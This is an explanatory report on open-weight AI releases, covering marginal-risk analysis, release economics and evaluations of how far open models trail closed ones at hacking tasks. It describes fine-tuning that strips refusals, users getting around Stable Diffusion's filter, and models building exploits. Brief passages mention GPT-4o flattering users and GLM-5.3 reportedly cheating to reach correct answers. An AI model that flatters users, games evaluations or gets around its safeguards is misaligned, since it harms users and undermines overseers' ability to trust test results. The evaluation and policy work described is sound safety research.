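# Effects of Open AI Model Releases on Misuse, Security and Innovation: What the Evidence Shows

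## Open release and what counts as its effect

Open release, in artificial intelligence, means publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through a website or a programming interface. Developers have argued over whether to release weights since at least 2019. Opponents of open release expect it to help criminals and to spread models that nobody can correct once they are released. Supporters expect lower prices, freer research and less power for a handful of companies. Both sides are making claims about cause and effect, which can't be tested only by counting what people do with open models.

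### What the weights give their holder

The weights are a file. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the file holds 117 billion numbers in 60.8 gibibytes, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model runs on a single high-end graphics processor. Customers of a closed service never receive such a file. They send text to the developer's servers and get text back, and the developer can monitor their requests, refuse them, close their accounts or retire the model.

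Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list five properties that distinguish open-weight models: broader access, more room for customisation, the ability to run the model locally, no way to withdraw it, and weak monitoring. Customisation mostly means fine-tuning, or further training on examples the user chooses, which can teach a model a neglected language or remove its refusals. Running the model locally lets a hospital or a bank keep confidential records on site, but it also prevents the developer from seeing how the model is used. Built-in filters do little to stop a determined user. Stability AI published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022 with a filter against sexual imagery. Kapoor and colleagues recount that users easily got around the filter, and pornographic images resembling real people soon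 spread online.

Open and closed models overlap in some respects. Some closed services also sell fine-tuning, which customers can use to weaken refusals, and people who can download an open model's weights may not be able to run them. The weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), which makes the model too large for almost any private computer to run. *Beyond Release* (2025) treats computing resources and technical usability as parts of access, alongside the release decision. Most people who use K3 will rent it from a hosting company, which can monitor its customers and cut them off much as a closed developer can.

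A developer cannot undo the publication of model weights. It can delete the file from its own site and ask others to do the same, which stops new downloads from those places. But existing copies remain, and anyone who has one can share it through a peer-to-peer network, where users send pieces of a file directly to one another and there is no central server to shut down. OpenAI has acknowledged that once its own model's weights are released, determined attackers can retrain the model for harm, and the company cannot add protections or revoke access. A developer who withholds weights can still publish them later.

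### Between private and fully open

Developers can choose from several degrees of openness. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) reproduces a gradient that the policy researcher Irene Solaiman drew up in 2023, which runs from fully proprietary models through staged and gated release to models with open weights and data.

| Release choice | Who can use the model | What the developer still controls | Example |
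|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Its own staff | Everything | The largest GPT-2 model when OpenAI announced it in February 2019 |
| Hosted service | Customers who accept the terms | Monitoring, refusals, account bans, withdrawal | GPT-3 |
| Access for vetted users | Approved applicants | Who gets in; very little once an applicant holds a copy | LLaMA, February 2023 |
| Delayed or staged release | A group that widens over time | Whether and when to take the next step | GPT-2 over 2019; Kimi K3 |
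| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce | Llama 2, gpt-oss |
| Open weights with data and code | Anyone, including people who want to study how training shaped the model | The same | BLOOM, Pythia |

The difference between the last two rows is roughly the difference between open-weight and open-source. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence to use, change and share it. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and the code that produced them, which is why Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, calls "open weight" the more accurate term. A researcher who wants to trace a model's bias back to its source needs the training data as well as the weights.

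Licences are a further complication. Under Kimi K3's licence, a firm that sells access to hosted models must sign a separate agreement with the developer before using K3 commercially if its group revenue exceeds 20 million dollars in twelve months. Willison gives the company credit for calling the model open-weight. The press was less careful, and *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) called it open-source. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the software analysts at RedMonk, points out that it is not settled whether copyright covers weights. If it does not, licences that rest on copyright have no legal basis.

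Developers, hosting platforms and governments all set release policy. Developers decide first, and platforms then decide which models to carry and on what terms. In May 2019, by OpenAI's account, Hugging Face, now the main site for downloading open models, chose not to release the large GPT-2 model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) assigns identity checks and usage monitoring largely to platforms, because the developer no longer stands between the user and the model. Governments can regulate publication or use. The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some obligations, while in late July 2026 the White House floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models. A study has to specify whose decision it measures, because a model removed from a platform survives in copies that are harder to find, while one that was never published is unavailable unless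 someone steals or leaks it.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

Publishing weights was ordinary practice in the 2010s. RedMonk traces it to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, and OpenAI released the weights of its first language model, GPT-1, in June 2018.

OpenAI departed from this practice with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in four sizes in February 2019. It published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters (another word for weights), partly out of concern about large-scale disinformation. The 355-million version followed in May and the 774-million version in August. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, but that it could not be aware of every threat. It then kept the weights of GPT-3 private, and much of the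 industry did the same with its own models.

On 24 February 2023, Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced the model and offered its weights under a noncommercial licence to academics, officials and industry researchers, case by case. On 3 March someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported. Meta at first tried to get the copies taken down. In June two US senators wrote to the company that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", in a letter that Senator Josh Hawley's office published. On 18 July, less than five months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2, which Meta (2023) described as open source and made free for research and commercial use.

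The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, with code and weights under the permissive MIT licence. DeepSeek (2025) reported that R1 performed on par with o1, then a leading closed model from OpenAI. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service, and it published the model's 2.8 trillion parameters on 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked the model behind two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol.

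Such gaps between a model's launch and the release of its weights have become common. RedMonk puts them at 10 to 14 days for Chinese models and often a hundred days or more for American ones, if the weights are released at all. It thinks the reasons are now more often commercial than safety-related.

### With the release and without it

The effect of a release is the outcome with it minus the outcome without it:

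effect = *Y*(release) − *Y*(no release)

Here *Y* can be anything measurable, such as the number of fraud cases in a year. No one can observe the second term, the counterfactual. After LLaMA leaked in 2023, anyone could look for spam written with it, but no one could check how much spam there would have been without the leak. Some of the same spammers would have used a different model, some would have written the messages by hand, and some would not have bothered. The leak is responsible only for the harm that would not have happened without it, which researchers call marginal risk.

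The outcome of a release does not by itself show what caused it. For example, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and found no strong evidence of misuse. Staging may have prevented misuse, but the model may also have been too weak to be worth misusing, or misuse may have gone undetected.

The measured effect of a release also depends on what the release is compared with. The developer might otherwise have kept the model private, sold it as a hosted service, or released the weights six months later. The effect also depends on how many developers withhold their weights. If only Moonshot had withheld K3, its users could have turned to other Chinese models with public weights, such as GLM 5.3, but they would not have had that option if every developer had done the same. Each single release may therefore have a small effect even if open release as a general practice has a large one, and a study of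 one does not measure the other.

Before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate what the release would add to the capabilities of existing open models. Its staff fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous in biology as they could make it, then ran the same tests on other open-weight models in their default state. On most tests, at least one of the other models came close, and OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. OpenAI was asking the right sort of question, but its answer covers only test scores and takes the other open models available that summer as given. It does not account for people who would use gpt-oss and no other model because it came from a familiar company or ran on the hardware they had.

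The effect also varies with who is using the model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts this into a formula. Suppose that, without a release, an actor comes across an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance of still having none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If the model adds an amount *q* to what the actor can do, then release adds on average

*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

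at time *t*. Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for scattered defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. One year on, release would still be adding 39% of *q* for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. For an opportunist with no other route, λ is close to zero and release adds nearly the whole of *q*. These rates are assumptions and nobody has measured them, so the percentages only illustrate the mechanism: withholding delays most the people with the fewest alternatives, whatever their intentions.

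### Why comparing open with closed models misleads

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without an open release, and comparing open models with closed ones does not reliably show the effect of openness. The two groups also differ in other ways, and any of these confounders could produce a difference in outcomes.

Open and closed models also differ in price, capability and country of origin. Björkegren cites two papers that found open-weight models available for 70 to 90% less than closed models of equal capability. In his sample of 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, open models tended to be further behind the best model available at the time. The leading closed models are mostly American, while many of the most used open models are Chinese. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked the open models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users'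 requests to many different models. Chinese models' share of the text processed by this group rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months, reaching 72.7% in January 2026.

If spammers prefer open models, they may want to avoid monitoring, or they may just want cheap text, which a closed model at the same price would supply equally well. If hackers prefer closed models, it may be because those models are better at hacking. A bank that turns down Kimi K3 may be fine with downloadable weights but strongly object to using software from Beijing.

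Adjusting for price is awkward because openness partly determines it. Any company can host published weights, subject to the licence, and undercut the developer. A study that compares only equally priced models removes this part of the effect, while a study that ignores price attributes to openness discounts that the developer might have offered anyway. On the day the K3 weights came out, Willison found seven providers offering the model on OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot seems to have chosen its low price itself, though perhaps with those rivals in mind.

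Comparing a single model before and after its open release avoids some of these problems. In July 2026, K3 was available only as a hosted service until the 27th, when it could also be downloaded. Its maker and abilities stayed the same, so they can't explain a change on that date. Other events that week could, and because Moonshot had announced the date in advance, some people may have reacted before the release.

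### Which outcomes

An open release has no single outcome *Y*. It can increase some kinds of harm while lowering prices, and no amount of data can determine how to weigh one against the other.

Misuse is deliberate harm. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven forms that people associate with open models: spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to the victim), cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images of real people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. Accidents are unintended harms, such as those caused when someone relies on a wrong answer. Security is the balance between attackers and defenders, and open models can shift it either way. RedMonk recounts that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, safeguards stopped closed models from helping with the defence, and Hugging Face turned to the open-weight model GLM.

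Among the economic effects, prices include both what users pay for open models and what closed developers charge once they face that competition. Research includes work that requires the weights, such as much of the study of a model's inner workings, and repeating earlier experiments, which is impossible once a company has retired the model they used. Adoption means who uses the models and for what. Download counts are at best a rough guide to adoption. Lambert and Brand point out that a large company can run an internal system indefinitely from one download, while automated software tests download the same small model repeatedly.

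## Theory: marginal risk and the incentives to release

People who use the idea of marginal risk still disagree about what to count and what to compare it with. To make these analyses more consistent, Kapoor and colleagues adapted threat modelling, a routine from computer security, into six steps for showing that open models make a particular danger worse. Economists have studied why a company would give away a model that cost millions to train. Their answers also matter for the evidence on harm, because companies don't choose at random which models to release.

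### The six steps

The analyst first names the threat: the kind of misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who would do it, since a lone hacker and a state agency have very different resources. The next step is to describe the risk that exists without open models. For instance, people made fake sexual images with Photoshop long before image generators existed. The analyst then identifies existing defences, such as spam filters or laws against distributing child abuse images.

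The analyst looks for evidence that open models add risk only at the fourth step. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds little, and so does one that writes phishing emails if ordinary filters stop them. A model that anyone can fine-tune to produce sexual images of a particular person does add risk, because making such images in Photoshop takes skill. The analyst can also compare an open release with a closed release of the same model, but then has to check how well the closed model's safeguards work, since users get around those too.

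The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of returning to an earlier version of a model, a defence that open weights rule out. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after outside testers found that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm. With open weights, new defences have to be mostly outside the model, for example in email services or software updates. Open models can help build some of these defences.

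Finally, the analyst states the assumptions behind the result, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will take them up.

Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse they had surveyed, against these steps. The table gives the results in words.

| Misuse studied | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Evidence of added risk | Ease of new defences | Assumptions |
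|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Cyberattacks | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Disinformation | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Voice-cloning scams | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Sexual images without consent | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
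| Child sexual abuse material | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the studies described the threat well but did not compare it with existing risks. The biology study did not compare the model's help with what anyone can find online. The disinformation study showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of running fake accounts and avoiding moderators, which is probably much larger. Only the study of child sexual abuse material completed every step. It found that realistic computer-generated images had made up under 1% of the material on the relevant forums, and traced most of them to Stable Diffusion.

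A study with a low score may still be correct, but it can't show on its own that open models increase harm. The scores date from February 2024 and cover one study per type of misuse, but according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two cases. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made without consent, where defences are weak, partly because the models run on an ordinary laptop or phone. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security holes automatically. Attackers already had free tools for this, and when the researchers showed ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 the same faulty code, both spotted the flaw. Monitoring a closed model would not help much, since a request to find a bug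 looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender.

That second judgement explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers have. During the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, safeguards stopped closed models from helping the defence, which is a reason to re-examine that assumption. The case also shows how the sixth step helps readers see which part of the argument has become dated.

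The framework offers no way to weigh added risk against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet, as its authors acknowledge.

### Forty attacks

Suppose that in one year 40 successful attacks use a particular open model, and that 28 of them would have succeeded with other tools. The marginal figure is 40 − 28 = 12. (These numbers and those that follow are invented.) If the open model made the other 28 attacks more damaging, the release is also responsible for that extra damage, which a count of attacks doesn't include.

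Suppose defenders add a filter that stops a quarter of the attacks, so that 30 succeed. If they built it only because of the release, the baseline is still 28 and the marginal figure falls to 2. If they would have built it anyway, it would also have cut the baseline by a quarter, to 21, and the marginal figure is 9. An analyst therefore has to know whether the defenders would have built the filter without the release, as well as how effective it is.

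Marginal risk can also be measured against future closed models. If these are more capable, an open model adds less risk. For example, if next year's closed models would let 36 of the original 40 attacks succeed, the open model would add only 4. But closed developers may also improve their safeguards, which would increase the open model's marginal risk. If only 20 of the attacks could then succeed without the open model, it would add 20.

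An analyst could instead use the technology of 2023 as the baseline. If only 10 of the attacks would have been possible then, the marginal risk is 30 attacks. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates this kind of baseline, which excludes modern AI systems, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of developers' safety policies found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. In this example, a claim of "low marginal risk" that doesn't state its baseline could mean either 4 attacks or 30.

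### Small increments and large totals

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each one can add an acceptable amount of risk while the total becomes intolerable. If each new model raises the number of attacks by 5% over the level before it, no single release looks alarming, but after 15 releases the number has more than doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and warns that it could end with the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology.

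Open models are especially prone to this problem because each one permanently becomes part of the baseline for the next. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open models of summer 2025, and any later developer can compare its own model with gpt-oss. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes such release decisions as based on a moving target. It adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

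An open release could also lead other developers to loosen the protections on their closed models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 and found that at least six referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, allowed weaker security for a model whose capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of less secure public models. Counting attacks made with the open model would not capture this effect.

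A developer who says that attackers could just use another model is also assuming that attackers know the other model exists, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues find the last assumption unlikely and the others questionable. Accidents are different from deliberate misuse, because if a second company offers a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, more people receive bad advice, whatever the first company does.

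Some critics object to marginal-risk reasoning on moral grounds. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Discovering that another laboratory is equally careless would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. A commenter on the post did the arithmetic for companies racing to build superhuman AI. The figures fit an 80% chance that each company succeeds and a 90% chance of catastrophe if any of them does. The chance of catastrophe is then 86.4% with two companies and 89.28% with three, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points. Each of the three can truthfully say it adds only that much, but these contributions total 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the danger the companies create together.

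Defenders of marginal risk reply that the problem is the baseline. If the fifteenth developer compares the world after its release with the world before the first release, the comparison shows the doubling. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues criticize the concept of marginal risk but still consider it generally sensible, because the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe is so hard to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that attention to marginal risk keeps restrictions proportionate.

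Another reply is that increments of risk don't have to accumulate if defences improve between releases. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* lists groups outside AI companies that can act, including social media platforms that moderate content, security firms that fix software and companies that control the ingredients of weapons. This is a fair point about phishing or fraud, where defenders can see attacks and adjust, but it's weaker where one successful attack would be a disaster. Defenders also need to know where open models spread and what people do with them, which Casper and colleagues stress is hard to track.

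The objection is valid when the baseline moves with every release, but it does not refute the concept of marginal risk. A developer deciding on one release needs to know what that release would change. A government deciding whether to permit such releases in general needs the fixed baseline, because its rule will cover the whole series.

### Why a company would give a model away

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, models a technology firm whose language model is better than the best open one. If the firm keeps the model closed, it can charge other companies for access. If it publishes the model, it loses that income, but other companies improve the model as they use it, and the firm's own products benefit. The quality *q* of a published model grows in each period to

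*q*′ = *q* + ψ*K*(firm) + φ*K*(others)

where *K* is the computing power that each side spends on fitting the model to its products, and ψ and φ are the rates at which that work improves the model. A closed model gets only the firm's own contribution, while the competing open model improves with the work of everyone who uses it instead. Only the decision to publish is final.

A firm deciding whether to release its model openly weighs growth against immediate revenue. Habibi shows that the choice depends on how far the firm is ahead of the best open model. If its lead is small, it couldn't charge much for access anyway, so it publishes the model. Above a certain lead, selling access is worth more than publishing.

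The decision also depends on the firm's size, which Habibi defines as its share of all the software products that could use the model. A small firm has few products that would benefit from faster improvement, so it prefers to sell access. A very large firm does most of the improving itself and gains little from outsiders. Firms in between are the most willing to publish. Habibi argues that even the largest technology companies belong in this middle group because language models have so many uses. IBM had the most patent applications for text generation in the data, but these covered only a quarter of the technical categories involved.

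The model also implies that a firm with a large lead has a motive to lobby for restrictions on open release, because it benefits when the open community is slow. A firm with a small lead benefits when that community is productive. Habibi chose the numerical values for illustration, so only the directions of these effects are informative.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, treat openness as disclosure, a matter of degree that includes documentation and tools as well as weights. In their model, which they revised in November 2026, a developer sells access to a company that builds an application. Disclosure lowers that company's cost of adapting the developer's model. It also lowers the cost of moving to a rival's model later, because the company can reuse published tools and configurations. Against this stands the company's experience with the first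 model, which in the basic version is useless with any other. The company stays if

*kQ* ≥ η

where *Q* is the amount of adaptation it has already done, *k* is how much that experience saves it in future, and η is the developer's openness.

The developer's strategy depends on how much experience saves. If it saves little, the developer discloses everything, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. If it saves more, the developer keeps the fee high but withholds enough information to keep the customer. If it saves a great deal, the developer cuts its fee so that the customer builds up experience quickly, which lets the developer disclose more again. With one set of the paper's illustrative values, openness drops from 1.5 to about 0.3 when *k* passes 0.19, and jumps from about 0.4 to 1.1 when *k* passes 0.24. So a company may become less open to keep its customers, even if its view of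 the risks hasn't changed.

Xu and colleagues warn that a law requiring full openness could backfire. A developer that can no longer keep its customer has no reason to offer a low fee at the start, and the higher fee can discourage adaptation more than the extra openness encourages it. This "openness trap", as they call it, seems to be narrow. Solving their equations with the same values gives a loss of welfare only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, at the top of the range they consider. The model also assumes that the developer sets the price of access. This assumption fits Alibaba, which publishes its Qwen models and sells access to them, but once weights are public, other hosts can undercut a high fee.

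Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, applied a related theory to data on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. They estimated that the short-run benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs, and concluded that the models' owners were counting on later gains from outside developers, whose work would improve the next model and attract more users. In their data, a hundred additional developers building on a model were associated with a rise of about 0.05 in its successor's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1.

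Jamison and Yu inferred the cost figure rather than observing it. They set it so that their model would reproduce the owners' actual choices, assuming that those choices maximised profit. The long-run value is therefore whatever makes those choices profitable. If a company had published its weights for prestige or by misjudgement, the method would still attribute the release to expected future profits. The sample also contains only open models, so it can't show why other companies kept theirs closed.

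### What data could test

The threshold prediction is relatively easy to check, because it requires only a record of which models were released openly and how good they were. Checking the inverted U requires a measure of how many suitable products each developer owns, and enough developers at both extremes. To test their own theory, Xu and colleagues suggest giving application teams different amounts of practice with one developer's model, then having them adapt both that model and a rival's to new tasks. Customers are locked in if practice saves work only on the familiar model, but not if it saves as much work on the rival's.

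A single release decision is weak evidence of a developer's motives. Meta published its Llama weights through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing the weights. Possible reasons for the change include a larger lead over open rivals, a new plan for keeping customers, or concern about misuse.

Habibi tested the threshold prediction with a regression on 86 models, relating whether a developer released a model openly to the model's lead over the best open model of the time. Both the lead and the model's absolute score are measured on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25 out of 100. A 10-point lead was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of open release. Once the regression included the lead, the absolute score made almost no difference to that chance.

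For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely than others to release a model openly. Google, Meta and Microsoft, the only large technology companies in the sample, were 21 points more likely to release openly than other for-profit developers, which makes them about as likely to do so as non-profit developers. This fits the rising side of the inverted U, but a comparison of only two groups, these three companies and everyone else, can't show whether the curve falls again.

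The regression shows a correlation in a small sample, limited to models with an MMLU score or an estimate of one. It also predates DeepSeek's R1 and the Chinese releases that followed. Moonshot AI fits the theory rather badly. It is a start-up without anything like Meta's range of products, yet it published the weights of a model that the company itself ranked behind only two closed models.

If developers with larger leads are less open, the reason could be profit or concern about misuse, since the further a model is ahead of the best open one, the more its release could add to what attackers can already do. OpenAI gave safety reasons for holding back GPT-2 in 2019, and Habibi's theory would have predicted much the same decision about its successor on commercial grounds. To separate the two motives, researchers would need cases in which they conflict, such as a model with a large commercial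 lead but no dangerous abilities.

### How selection distorts comparisons

Whatever the motive, companies tend to publish the models that are least far ahead. A comparison of open and closed models then mixes two things:

observed difference = effect of openness on the models released + difference that would exist if all were closed

Open models can have fewer incidents on average than closed ones even when opening a model makes it more dangerous, because companies may mostly open their trailing models. Suppose there are ten leading models, which would each contribute to 30 incidents a year if closed, and ten trailing models, which would each contribute to 10. Opening any model adds 8 incidents a year. If companies open two of the leading models and eight of the trailing ones, the open models average 22 incidents a year and the closed ones average 26.

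The same selection can hide benefits. If customers prefer leading models, open ones will attract less use on average, even if publishing the weights made each of them more popular. Selection also explains part of the capability gap between open and closed models, because a company that keeps its best model private widens the gap even if no open developer has fallen behind.

Comparing models of equal quality removes this distortion. In the example, leading models have 38 incidents if open and 30 if closed, and the difference is the correct figure of 8. In practice, however, developers also know things that benchmarks don't measure. If they publish only models that scored low in their private tests of dangerous abilities, open models will look safer than closed ones with the same benchmark scores. Companies also seldom publish a model with a large lead, so researchers have few examples of the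 releases they would learn most from.

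## Capability tests: how far open models trail closed ones

The simplest way to compare open and closed models is to give them the same tests. Evaluators often express the result as a capability lag, the time between the release of an open-weight model and the earlier release of the first closed model that scored about as well.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the uncertainty is large. Epoch's interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6.

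The lag matters for security because it gives defenders time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system) without human help. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic's own staff, reports that these defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Once an open model can do the same work, attackers can use it, so defenders have roughly the length of the lag to fix what they found.

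Developers can give defenders slightly more time by launching a model before publishing its weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, holding the weights back for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Some defenders can't do much with a few extra weeks or even months. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, thinks a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

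### Short tasks and a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first estimate of the lag between open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, in areas such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and cryptography. Eighteen need a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that models process) per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus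 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The models also attacked "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model starts with access to one part of the network and has to plan and carry out the rest of the attack. AISI ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

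AISI concluded from these results that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. One result doesn't fit the newer range, because V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the best closed models when it came out.

The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' own prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI used other hosts for the open models, so actual costs may differ. Because AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, its estimate of the lag doesn't account for these savings. An attacker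 could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but this helps only if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adapt its setup to maximize their performance. It gives the network results less weight than the narrow-task results because it has only a few networks. When a model stalls, the results don't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

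AISI also warned that its estimate is not a forecast. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest jumps AISI had measured. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before those jumps, so it was unclear how long the next open models would take to match the newer ones.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, before any open model had caught up with the April jumps. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it while it was still available only as a hosted service. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

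K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the network in six of ten attempts by mid-May. K3 was at least two months behind if one complete attack is enough to count as catching up, but it had not yet caught up if a model must succeed in more than half its attempts.

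The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code on web pages. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each milestone, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 did not reach the last milestone on any of the flaws, whereas the best closed models reached it on 20 on average. An attacker needs that milestone to take over a computer, so K3's score understates how far it trailed the leading models.

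A month later, GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's study, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). That difference could easily be chance. Z.ai published the weights at the end of August, so an open model matched the April jump on this test four to five months later.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in open models being seen as dangerous, but other evaluators also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models. One of them, the security company Irregular, tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models eight months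 earlier, with GPT-5.2.

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on a task closer to an attacker's actual work. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes security fixes in its source code before it ships them to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from these fixes and built exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Just opening a malicious web page could have let an attacker steal a user's files and passwords. Software makers can reduce this danger by shipping fixes sooner after they publish them.

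### Why the estimates differ

CAISI calculates its lags from a combined score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) borrows a method from the design of school exams, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)))

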